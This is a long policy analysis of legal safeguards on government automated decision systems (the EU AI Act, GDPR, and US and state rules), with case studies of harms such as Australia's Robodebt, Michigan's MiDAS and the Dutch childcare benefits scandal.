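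On balance, there is a good case for giving an outside body those powers across the government but requiring its approval for only a few dozen systems, such as those that can stop someone's income or lead to detention. The body could have 60 days to decide, after which the agency could go ahead unless the body had found a specific defect. The agency's reviewers would handle the other systems, and inspectors general would check samples of their work. SBA's managers could still argue that a flag on a loan is only a lead, but they would have to persuade someone outside SBA before the software flagged a real borrower.

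## Binding legislation in Europe and US states

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so the woman whose disability payment stopped cannot use it against the agency. Legislation can give her a claim in court and let a regulator order the agency to switch off the fraud model. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators such powers, but its rules for most consequential government systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Europeans rely mainly on data-protection law. California also has legislation on its agencies' systems, but the agencies reported having none that it covers.

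### Government uses on the high-risk list

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every EU country. It divides duties between the "provider," which develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer," which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own fraud model is both a provider and a deployer.

The Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk, in an annex that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. These are the main ones for public bodies:

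| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Judging who qualifies for essential public benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
| Emergency services | Classifying emergency calls and deciding who gets help first |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Education | Deciding on admission, grading, watching for cheating |
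| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling suspects |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveler poses; helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Courts | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

The list has gaps. Its policing entries concern people rather than places, so software that predicts burglaries street by street seems to fall outside them, even if it determines which address the police visit. The list also omits taxation, so the high-risk rules would not normally cover a model that selects returns for an ordinary audit. Most hand-coded rules are outside the Act altogether, as they are outside M-25-21. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system is AI under the Act,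 because the software must infer its outputs from the data it receives.

The European Commission reads the Act broadly for systems on the list. Its page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler, who decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers this software high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because a flag can lead to "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal." It also considers software that assesses applications for income support and ranks them for processing high-risk, partly because the ranking affects when people get the money.

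The Small Business Administration's managers took almost the opposite position on their fraud pilot. The Commission's position answers the objection to OPM's approach to hiring, since it counts the effect of a ranking on people whose files are at the bottom of the pile. However, the guidelines are still a draft from May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

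A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission draws some fine distinctions here:

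| Tool for a benefits official | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's case | High-risk |
| Translation of applications | Exempt |
| Summary of medical reports, which the official must also review | Exempt |

The last example is the most doubtful, because a busy official may read only the summary. The exemption depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, so a provider can qualify by writing "always consult the original" in its instructions, even if benefits officials don't do so. Under the draft guidelines, an agency that changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether officials who stop opening the reports have changed the tool's purpose.

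A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk and so cannot use the exemption, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behavior, health or work performance. The fraud model predicts whether a claimant is cheating, and the hiring tool predicts how good an applicant would be, so neither would qualify. This rule is easier to apply than the American test because an auditor can establish that a program scores people without finding out how much weight an official gave the score.

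The provider classifies the system first, under the supervision of the national regulator for the Act, called a "market surveillance authority." A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes into use, give the documentation to the regulator on request, and register the system in an EU database.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made that database less useful by deleting two items from the registration form for exempt systems. One was the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. The entry will still show which of the four conditions the provider relies on, such as a "narrow procedural task", but not why the provider thinks it applies. US agencies have to publish a reason when they exempt a use from a presumed category, though the reason is often poor.

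### The rights assessment and the public database

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the six parts of this assessment:

1. the process in which the agency will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
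5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The third and fourth parts could reveal the fraud model's problem with people who move often, because the agency would have to identify them as a group and describe what happens to them if the model wrongly stops their payments. The agency must update the assessment when these facts change.

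M-25-21 requires an impact assessment to include evidence of the system's benefits, a review by someone who did not help build it, and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. The Act's impact assessment requires none of these. Instead, the Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. That makes sense for a product that 50 cities buy, but each city would still need to check the results against its own mix of claims.

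The agency must send the results to the regulator, which the American rules do not require, but it does not have to wait for approval. A regulator that receives hundreds of these forms may read few of them, but it will have a record from before the system went into use, which the agency cannot quietly improve after a complaint.

Under the amended Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request any documentation they need from the AI regulator, which must obtain it from the provider or the agency if necessary. Going through the regulator could slow these requests down, though the bodies keep any powers they already have to ask directly.

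The amendment also makes it easier to test for discrimination. Agencies may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. Without such data, an agency can hardly calculate how often the fraud model wrongly flags people from different ethnic groups. The European Union gives the example of risk scores for public permits and licenses, which can shut some groups out of services. But the new provision on agencies' use of this data permits such tests without requiring them.

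Public authorities must also register their own use of high-risk systems and include a summary of the rights assessment. Police and migration authorities register in a non-public section. An authority that uses an exempt system does not have to register its use. The database could therefore show that a company sells a tool for summarizing benefit claims without showing which benefits offices have bought it.

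### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The amendment, which took effect on July 27, postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring and some predictions that an individual will commit a crime |
| August 2, 2025 | The chapter on penalties, with some exceptions |
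| August 2, 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, but not the high-risk requirements |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, policing, migration and hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

In December 2026, the bans are therefore the main part of the Act that limits how government agencies may judge people. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. The ban on the last of these, which concerns AI-generated intimate images, took effect this month.

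Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* notes that the registration duty formally applied from August 2, 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the article containing it. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk was postponed, so the duty has little practical effect until the end of 2027.

The last date in the table, August 2030, is the compliance deadline for existing government systems. An agency that puts the fraud model into service in November 2027 has until then to comply, unless it significantly changes the design sooner. The model could therefore stop payments for almost three years without a rights assessment under the Act. The extra time covers a type of system rather than each copy, so an agency could buy an older product in 2028 and have the same deadline, as long as the design has not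 changed. Some agencies will be tempted to launch before the cutoff for the extra time and to put off improvements that might count as significant changes. Private companies' older systems have no final deadline.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. A company or agency that follows a recognized standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many countries had also been slow to set up their regulators.

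Those are fair reasons not to punish a small software company for guessing wrong about the required accuracy tests. They are less convincing for the rights assessment, because a benefits agency can work out who would lose money if its fraud model were wrong without a European standard.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real," so the EU has mostly gained time. If she is right, agencies will face much the same burden in December 2027, and some may well call for another postponement.

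### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The article allows exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorized by law.

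In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve" on every case. The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

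The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, because SCHUFA would say that it had only calculated the score, and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had done so. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

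The same reasoning could apply to the fraud model. Suppose a contractor scores claims and the agency suspends 98 of every 100 claims scoring above 0.80. A claimant could argue that the score is the decision, even though an official signed each suspension. The agency would then have to show that a law authorizes this kind of automated decision and provides suitable safeguards. If officials cleared 59 of the 100 after reading the files, her argument would be much weaker. The case concerned private lending, so national courts still have to decide how far it extends to benefits, tax and policing.

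"Draws strongly" resembles "a principal basis" in M-25-21, and neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. A US agency interprets its own test and can exempt itself, whereas in Europe a claimant can ask a court to examine what officials actually did. A second ruling, in February 2025, helps claimants prepare their cases. In a dispute involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company used to reach an automated result about them. Trade secrecy does not automatically override this right. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

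National law can go further. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision, lets them appeal to a human reviewer and opens the algorithm to public records requests, according to *AI Use by the US Government*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. They call the law arguably the "international gold standard." The notice requirement would probably help the woman most.

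Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, but Parliament loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act generally allows significant automated decisions as long as people can learn of them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement," so having someone approve it without review should not exempt it from these rules in Britain either.

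### Dutch audits and British records

The childcare benefits scandal gave the Netherlands more reason than most countries to monitor its algorithms. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, examined nine algorithms that public bodies used. Only three met all of its basic requirements, which covered matters such as responsibility, data, privacy and security.

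For its broader October 2024 audit, the auditors asked 70 central government organizations about their AI and counted 433 systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used, and only 5 percent of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register. The government had launched the register in December 2022, but no law required organizations to use it. Although some of the missing systems were experiments or harmless office tools that few people would expect to find there, the register in 2024 still gave a very incomplete picture of the AI the Dutch government was using.

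Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government asks public bodies to publish how an algorithmic tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute.

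Departments were slow to comply. They had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, though they have published more since. The early figure suggests that calling a policy compulsory does not ensure compliance. Nearly a year after this one began, there was no regulator to complain to and no penalty for a missing record.

In one important case, the older Freedom of Information Act proved more effective than the transparency standard. In late 2024, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used the Act to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' internal assessment of a model used to detect fraud in applications for benefit advances. The department had found that the model selected people at different rates depending on characteristics such as age, disability and nationality. Officials could withhold parts of the document, but they could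 not ignore the request, as departments had apparently been able to ignore the transparency standard.

Compulsory registers are rare elsewhere. Das and Guha cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported requiring agencies to list their uses.

### How California found no high-risk systems

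A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, required the state's Department of Technology to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, plan or buy. For each system, the inventory must describe the data, the measures that reduce the risk of errors and discrimination, and any way to contest a decision. The first inventory was due in September 2024.

California's inventory of high-risk automated decision systems was empty, Khari Johnson reported in the news outlet CalMatters in 2025. None of the nearly 200 state bodies that the Department of Technology asked had disclosed a high-risk system, and the department relied on their answers.

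That result is hard to believe. The corrections department scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and the law explicitly covers criminal justice. At the end of 2020, the state's unemployment agency suspended payments on 1.1 million claims that fraud-detection software from Thomson Reuters had marked as suspicious. The legislature's analysts later estimated that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. That happened before the law existed, so it does not prove that the agency gave a false answer in 2024, but it shows how much harm such a system can do while the state has no list of them.

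The definition seems broad at first. It covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about jobs, housing, health care and credit. The word "assist" should bring in a fraud score that an official merely consults. Yet the definition leaves an agency several ways to say no:

- **Discretion:** if a high score automatically triggers an identity check, the agency can claim that nobody exercised discretion.
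- **Effect:** it can attribute the suspension to the official who reviewed the case rather than to the score.
- **Output:** the law covers "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation, so an agency could argue that a two-page summary of a file does not count.

None of these arguments is strong for a tool that scores prisoners, but the bigger problem is that agencies did not have to make them. An agency could answer "none" without listing the systems it had considered or explaining why they fell outside the definition, and the law did not require any outside body to check. M-25-21 is only a memorandum, but it is better on this point because it requires written reasons for some exemptions.

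Connecticut also passed a law in 2023, which requires an inventory of every AI system that state agencies use, whether or not anyone considers it risky. Agencies therefore cannot empty the list by deciding that none of their systems are high-risk, though they can still forget to list a system or understate what it does. Each entry must state whether the system independently makes, informs or materially supports decisions, and whether the state assessed its impact before use. Since February 2024, agencies have also had to check that a new system will not lead to unlawful discrimination before they start using it.

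California could fix much of this by first asking agencies to list all their systems, as Connecticut does. Someone outside the agencies could then decide which are high-risk, starting with the fraud and reoffending scores.

### What binding law has changed

Courts and regulators have already used binding law to stop government systems and punish the bodies that ran them, mostly under privacy and human-rights law rather than new AI legislation. In 2020, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government records to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit fraud. The judges found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. In 2022, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over an illegal blacklist of people it suspected of fraud.

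No American inspector general can impose a fine like that. The fine only moves money from one part of the government to another, so the loss may not worry an official much. But a public finding that an agency broke the law is harder to dismiss than an auditor's recommendation, and it also helps victims who want to sue.

The AI Act may add less to these penalties than its maximum fines suggest. It allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, for breaking many of its rules on high-risk systems. But each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and how much. That maximum does not apply to skipping the rights assessment, so the penalty for doing so will depend on national law. In a country that exempts its agencies from fines, the regulator would have to rely on orders to correct or withdraw the system.

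Legislation has done much less to settle which systems count. Under the AI Act, the provider decides first, and in California each agency decided for itself. The Act lets a regulator correct a wrong label, a power no regulator had in the dispute over the Small Business Administration's pilot. It is impossible to know before the rules apply whether regulators will use that power on their own governments. They will need enough staff to look for unregistered systems, because a benefits office that wrongly considers its software exempt will not send them a rights assessment.

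## Harms that fall outside the safeguards

In Australia, the government used a simple calculation to claim A$1.76 billion in debts without a lawful basis. In Michigan, an unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Both systems seem to have followed rules written by people, so M-25-21 would not have applied to them even if a US federal agency had run them.

### Four kinds of gap

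A harmful system can escape the minimum practices for several reasons:

| Cause | What M-25-21 leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Software that follows only human-written rules, or that learns only by repeating an observed practice exactly | A formula that stops payments after two changes of details |
| Exemption | AI in national security systems, and AI at the intelligence agencies | A model that an intelligence agency uses to screen its job applicants |
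| Classification | Uses that an official judges not to be high-impact | The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot |
| Administration by others | Systems that states or private insurers run for themselves, even with federal money | A state's software for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid |

A Chief AI Officer can correct a wrong classification at any time. The other three gaps are part of the policy, so closing them would take a new memorandum or an act of Congress.

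Some systems fall outside the safeguards for more than one reason, and others are formally covered but missing from the public record. Brookings notes that the federal inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025.

### How Robodebt worked

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government adjusts each payment accordingly. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had reported too little:

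1. The system took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the job.
2. It compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not supply enough evidence, it treated the average as true and calculated a debt.
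5. The government then collected the money, sometimes by using private debt collectors or taking tax refunds.

The old process had also begun with tax records, but staff investigated only the most suspicious 20,000 or so of about 300,000 mismatches a year. They could require employers to supply pay records, but under the new system the department stopped using that power and left people to find their own payslips, some of them six or seven years old. It planned about 783,000 checks for 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before. These figures come from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

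### The averaging error in figures

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. This is a simplified version of the real test. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer's tax record shows A$26,000 in pay but wrongly shows that she worked there all year.

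| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Correct benefit in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The recipient owed nothing, but the system counted her wages from the first half of the year against her benefit in the second. If she did not reply, it could add a 10 percent recovery fee, for a total of A$6,435.

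Averaging can also produce an error in the person's favor. Someone who is on the benefit all year and earns A$0 and A$400 in alternate fortnights should receive A$850 for each pair of fortnights. Averaging those earnings to A$200 a fortnight would raise the calculated entitlement to A$900, so the system could miss a real overpayment. The department told the Ombudsman that it had not modelled how often the method would overstate or understate debts.

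The method worked only if people earned about the same amount every fortnight, and few did. Peter Whiteford analyzed government data for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. His summary on Austaxpolicy shows that fewer than 3 percent of young people who had earnings while on benefits had a stable income over a whole year. The share was about 5 percent for unemployed adults and 5 to 10 percent for parents on benefits.

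Glenn describes several people who had this problem. A casual security guard confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777 that the department later reduced to zero. The debts of five people he describes fell from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210, a reduction of 93 percent, after the department looked at their actual earnings. They had all complained, so their cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole scheme.

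The "20 percent error rate" that critics quoted at the time was the share of people who received a letter, explained the mismatch and ended up with no debt. The rate was about the same under the manual process, and it left out people who never replied and were charged too much.

### What Robodebt cost and why the checks failed

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. A debt could be unlawful even if the person had been overpaid, because the government lacked adequate evidence for the amount. Some people told the court of hunger, severe anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand.

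The government canceled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in the first settlement. In June 2026, a court approved a second settlement, which provides A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average. The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That appears to consist of the canceled and refunded debts plus the two settlements, so a large part of it is money the government never collected.

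Several checks could have stopped the scheme much earlier. By May 2017, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals had issued about 29 decisions rejecting income averaging. The government neither appealed these decisions to a court nor changed the system, and Murphy points out that doing either could have prevented much of the harm. Instead, the government kept sending demands to people who had not appealed, even though those who did appeal could win.

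The Ombudsman's investigation did not stop it either. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This standard was weak because the information was incomplete in exactly the cases where averaging went wrong. He did recommend a full evaluation before any expansion and suggested testing a large sample of debts.

Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled officials who were helping to prepare the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution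 because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

In 2021, Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew Robodebt was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that senior public servants did know, which led the victims' lawyers to challenge the first settlement, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

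### Whether US rules would have caught Robodebt

Dividing annual pay by the number of fortnights is a human-written rule, so M-25-21 would not require a US agency that did this to list the calculation in the inventory, test it or offer an appeal. Canada's directive would probably apply, because officials chose to use averages and no law required them to.

If M-25-21 applied, testing before deployment would be its most useful practice. The Australian department already had thousands of closed cases in which staff had obtained real pay records. Within a few weeks, it could have run the averaging method on 1,000 of them and compared the results.

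The impact assessment would have been less reliable, because it includes no question about whether the law permits the calculation. An independent reviewer might have raised that question, but probably not if officials had withheld the 2014 advice from her as well.

An older US law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, fits the problem much better. It generally bars federal agencies from cutting someone's benefits because of a computer match until they have independently verified the information, notified the person and allowed time to contest it. Where relevant, the agency must also confirm when the person actually had the income, which Robodebt only estimated. The act has exceptions and does not cover every comparison of records, but it applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

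### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' reports. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's pay evenly over a period, in this case a quarter of the year, and treat the result as evidence of unreported earnings.

MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also accused people of fraud. It sent claimants a short questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reading the file. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state seized tax refunds and took money from wages to collect these debts.

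The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions:

| How the agency reached the decision | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings of fraud | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 44,100 | 70% |

The better-known 93 percent figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic decisions. The second row is also worrying, because almost half the accusations were wrong even when a person was involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't show that human involvement halved the error rate.

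Michigan refunded about $21 million, but a refund does not restore a lost home or a damaged credit record. In 2022, seven years after the automatic findings stopped, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Its highest court had already ruled that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights.

M-25-21 would have excluded MiDAS on two separate grounds. A state agency ran the system, and its fraud findings appear to have come from fixed logic rather than a model trained on past cases. The US Department of Labor did have some authority, because it oversees state unemployment programs. In October 2015, it told states to verify the results of a computer match before deciding that a claimant owed money.

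Testing on closed cases would probably have exposed an error rate this high within days. Even without a test, the agency could have asked why so many of the people it accused had not replied. Their silence was poor evidence of fraud, because the only message may have been in an account they did not check.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is different because the tax administration used a model that learned from past cases. The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials could see that the model had selected a file but not why, so they had little basis for questioning the selection.

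After a check, the tax administration often demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill or could not produce a document. For example, a family that received €12,000 and could prove €11,500 of its costs could face a demand for the full €12,000, when a proportionate claim would have been a few hundred euros.

The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. This fine was separate from the one over the administration's fraud blacklist.

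The risk model caused only some of this harm. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used a particular childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing repayments came from how officials and judges read the law. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019, so for years parents could lose even after a human checked their file and they appealed and went to court.

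M-25-21 would cover a similar fraud model at a US federal agency, and the impact assessment should reveal that the model used citizenship. But an agency could test the model thoroughly, and even compare error rates by nationality, without asking whether a family should lose €12,000 over a missing receipt. Preventing that penalty would take a change in the benefit rules or a court willing to reject them.

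### National security and intelligence

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, and many classified systems, but generally not routine payroll and personnel software. M-25-21 encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices for their other AI but does not require it.

The Defense Department is exempt from listing individual uses, so if it used a model to screen civilian job applicants, a rejected applicant could be covered by every safeguard and still have no way to learn that the model exists.

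Some secrecy is justified, because a public description of a system for detecting spies could help spies avoid it. Vought's memorandum points to separate policies for these systems, including the intelligence community's own ethics principles. Internal lawyers, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can review the systems. However, someone the system wrongly flags may never find out, and so can hardly appeal. The gap is therefore a serious risk, though its actual harm is very hard to measure from outside.

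### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for a match in government databases. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security runs the app for law enforcement and treats it as high-impact. The national security exemption therefore does not explain why the app's harms fall outside the safeguards.

As with other federal systems, the department reviews the app itself, and its inspector general or GAO can audit it afterward.

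A person the app misidentifies has little immediate redress. M-25-21 calls for human review and an appeal "when appropriate," but she needs help on the street, within minutes. She can show the agent a passport or driver's license, but this helps only if the agent believes the document over the match. If agents detain her, a lawyer can ask a judge to order her release, and later she can file a claim for damages against the government. She can also complain to the department's civil rights office, which lost most of its staff in 2025.

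A small error rate could affect many people. If agents scanned 100,000 faces and the app named the wrong person once in every 200 scans, 500 people would have to prove who they were. The real rate may be higher or lower, and it probably depends on the software, the light and the angle of the photo.

The app has made at least one documented error. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon, at least one of which must have been wrong. Agents had detained her before they scanned her face, so the case does not show that a false match caused her detention.

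### Contractors and insurers in Medicare

In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, began a trial in six states. It hired technology companies to review requests for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee operations, using AI before Medicare agrees to pay. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they turn down requests. A licensed clinician must make any decision to deny payment.

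M-25-21 covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf, and it presumes that "the allocation of care in the context of public insurance" is high-impact. The companies' tools therefore seem to be covered, unless HHS decides that the clinician's judgment means the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. HHS's 2025 inventory listed two high-impact uses, and neither was for reviewing treatment. HHS may have listed the companies' tools under a different label or left them out.

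Medicare supervises the contractors and can penalize them for poor performance. A doctor can resubmit a rejected request as often as necessary, or speak to a reviewer. But the formal appeal starts only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. A patient whose doctor won't take that financial risk goes without the treatment and can't appeal, because there is no refused bill.

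The payment method gives companies a reason to reject too much, although Medicare also adjusts their pay for quality. This incentive is a risk, but it does not by itself show that the AI has denied anyone necessary care.

More than half of Medicare's members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. An insurer that uses AI to manage its own plan is probably not acting "on behalf of" the agency in the sense of M-25-21, though the phrase is ambiguous. But since 2024, Medicare has separately required these insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, so they may not rely on an algorithm alone. Patients can also appeal a refusal before treatment.

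There is good evidence that Medicare Advantage plans have wrongly refused requests, but not that AI caused the refusals. HHS's inspector general estimated in 2022 that 13 percent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That estimate included decisions made by people and by ordinary software.

### State Medicaid eligibility systems

States run Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, and the federal government provides most of the funding. In 2023, a simple software error caused nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, to lose their coverage.

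States have to check once a year whether each Medicaid member still qualifies, using data they already hold if possible. Children can usually qualify at a higher family income than their parents. Suppose the limit is 138 percent of the poverty line for adults and 200 percent for children, and a family's income is 160 percent. The parents no longer qualify, but the software should renew the children automatically. In about 30 states, the software checked the household as a unit instead. When it could not renew everyone, it sent the family a form, and if the family did not return it, the children lost their insurance too.

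M-25-21 would not have applied, because the states ran the systems and the error was in a hand-coded rule. But the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had authority over the program. It noticed the problem in the summer of 2023, told states to stop the affected cancellations and required them to restore people's coverage.

Members also have stronger rights here than in most of the other cases. States must give notice before ending coverage, and a person who requests a hearing in time can usually stay insured until it is over. Those rights help less if the notice goes to an old address. The CMS order was more valuable because it also restored coverage for people who had never complained.

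### The case for narrow coverage

There are good arguments against extending the safeguards to all software that affects people, though that would be the simplest response to Robodebt and MiDAS. One is that agencies have few people who can apply the safeguards. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical staff since 2016, and just under 3 percent of them mentioned AI. Only 160 listings since the start of 2025 were for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

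Assessing every program would also spread reviewers thinly. If a department had 2,000 rule-based programs and each assessment took 40 hours, the work would take about 44 people a year, and most of them would be checking things like payroll formulas. Reviewers tired from so many routine assessments might well approve another program as harmful as Robodebt.

Delay can also cause harm. On Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argue that competent AI translation is better than none when a border officer has no human interpreter available, and that many alarming entries in the federal inventory could describe responsible programs. They also point out that some objections to government AI are really objections to the policy it carries out, which fairly describes part of the Dutch scandal.

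The remaining argument is that existing law already covers these harms, and the cases give it mixed support. It fits Medicaid fairly well, where a federal agency could order every state to fix the error within months. In Australia and Michigan, the law favored the victims from the beginning, but both systems still ran for years. In the Netherlands, the courts upheld the harsh repayments.

Existing law seems to work best when someone can order a correction for everyone affected, and poorly when each person has to discover the error and appeal alone, especially if the agency can lose those appeals without changing its practice.

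Limited staffing is a good reason not to cover all software, but a weak reason to leave out the most dangerous kind. OMB could extend testing and human review to any program that stops a payment, creates a debt or issues a fraud accusation before a person has examined the case. If 30 of the department's 2,000 programs did so, assessing them at 40 hours each would take one person less than a working year. Ordinary auditors could test averaging on old pay records, since this requires no expertise in AI.

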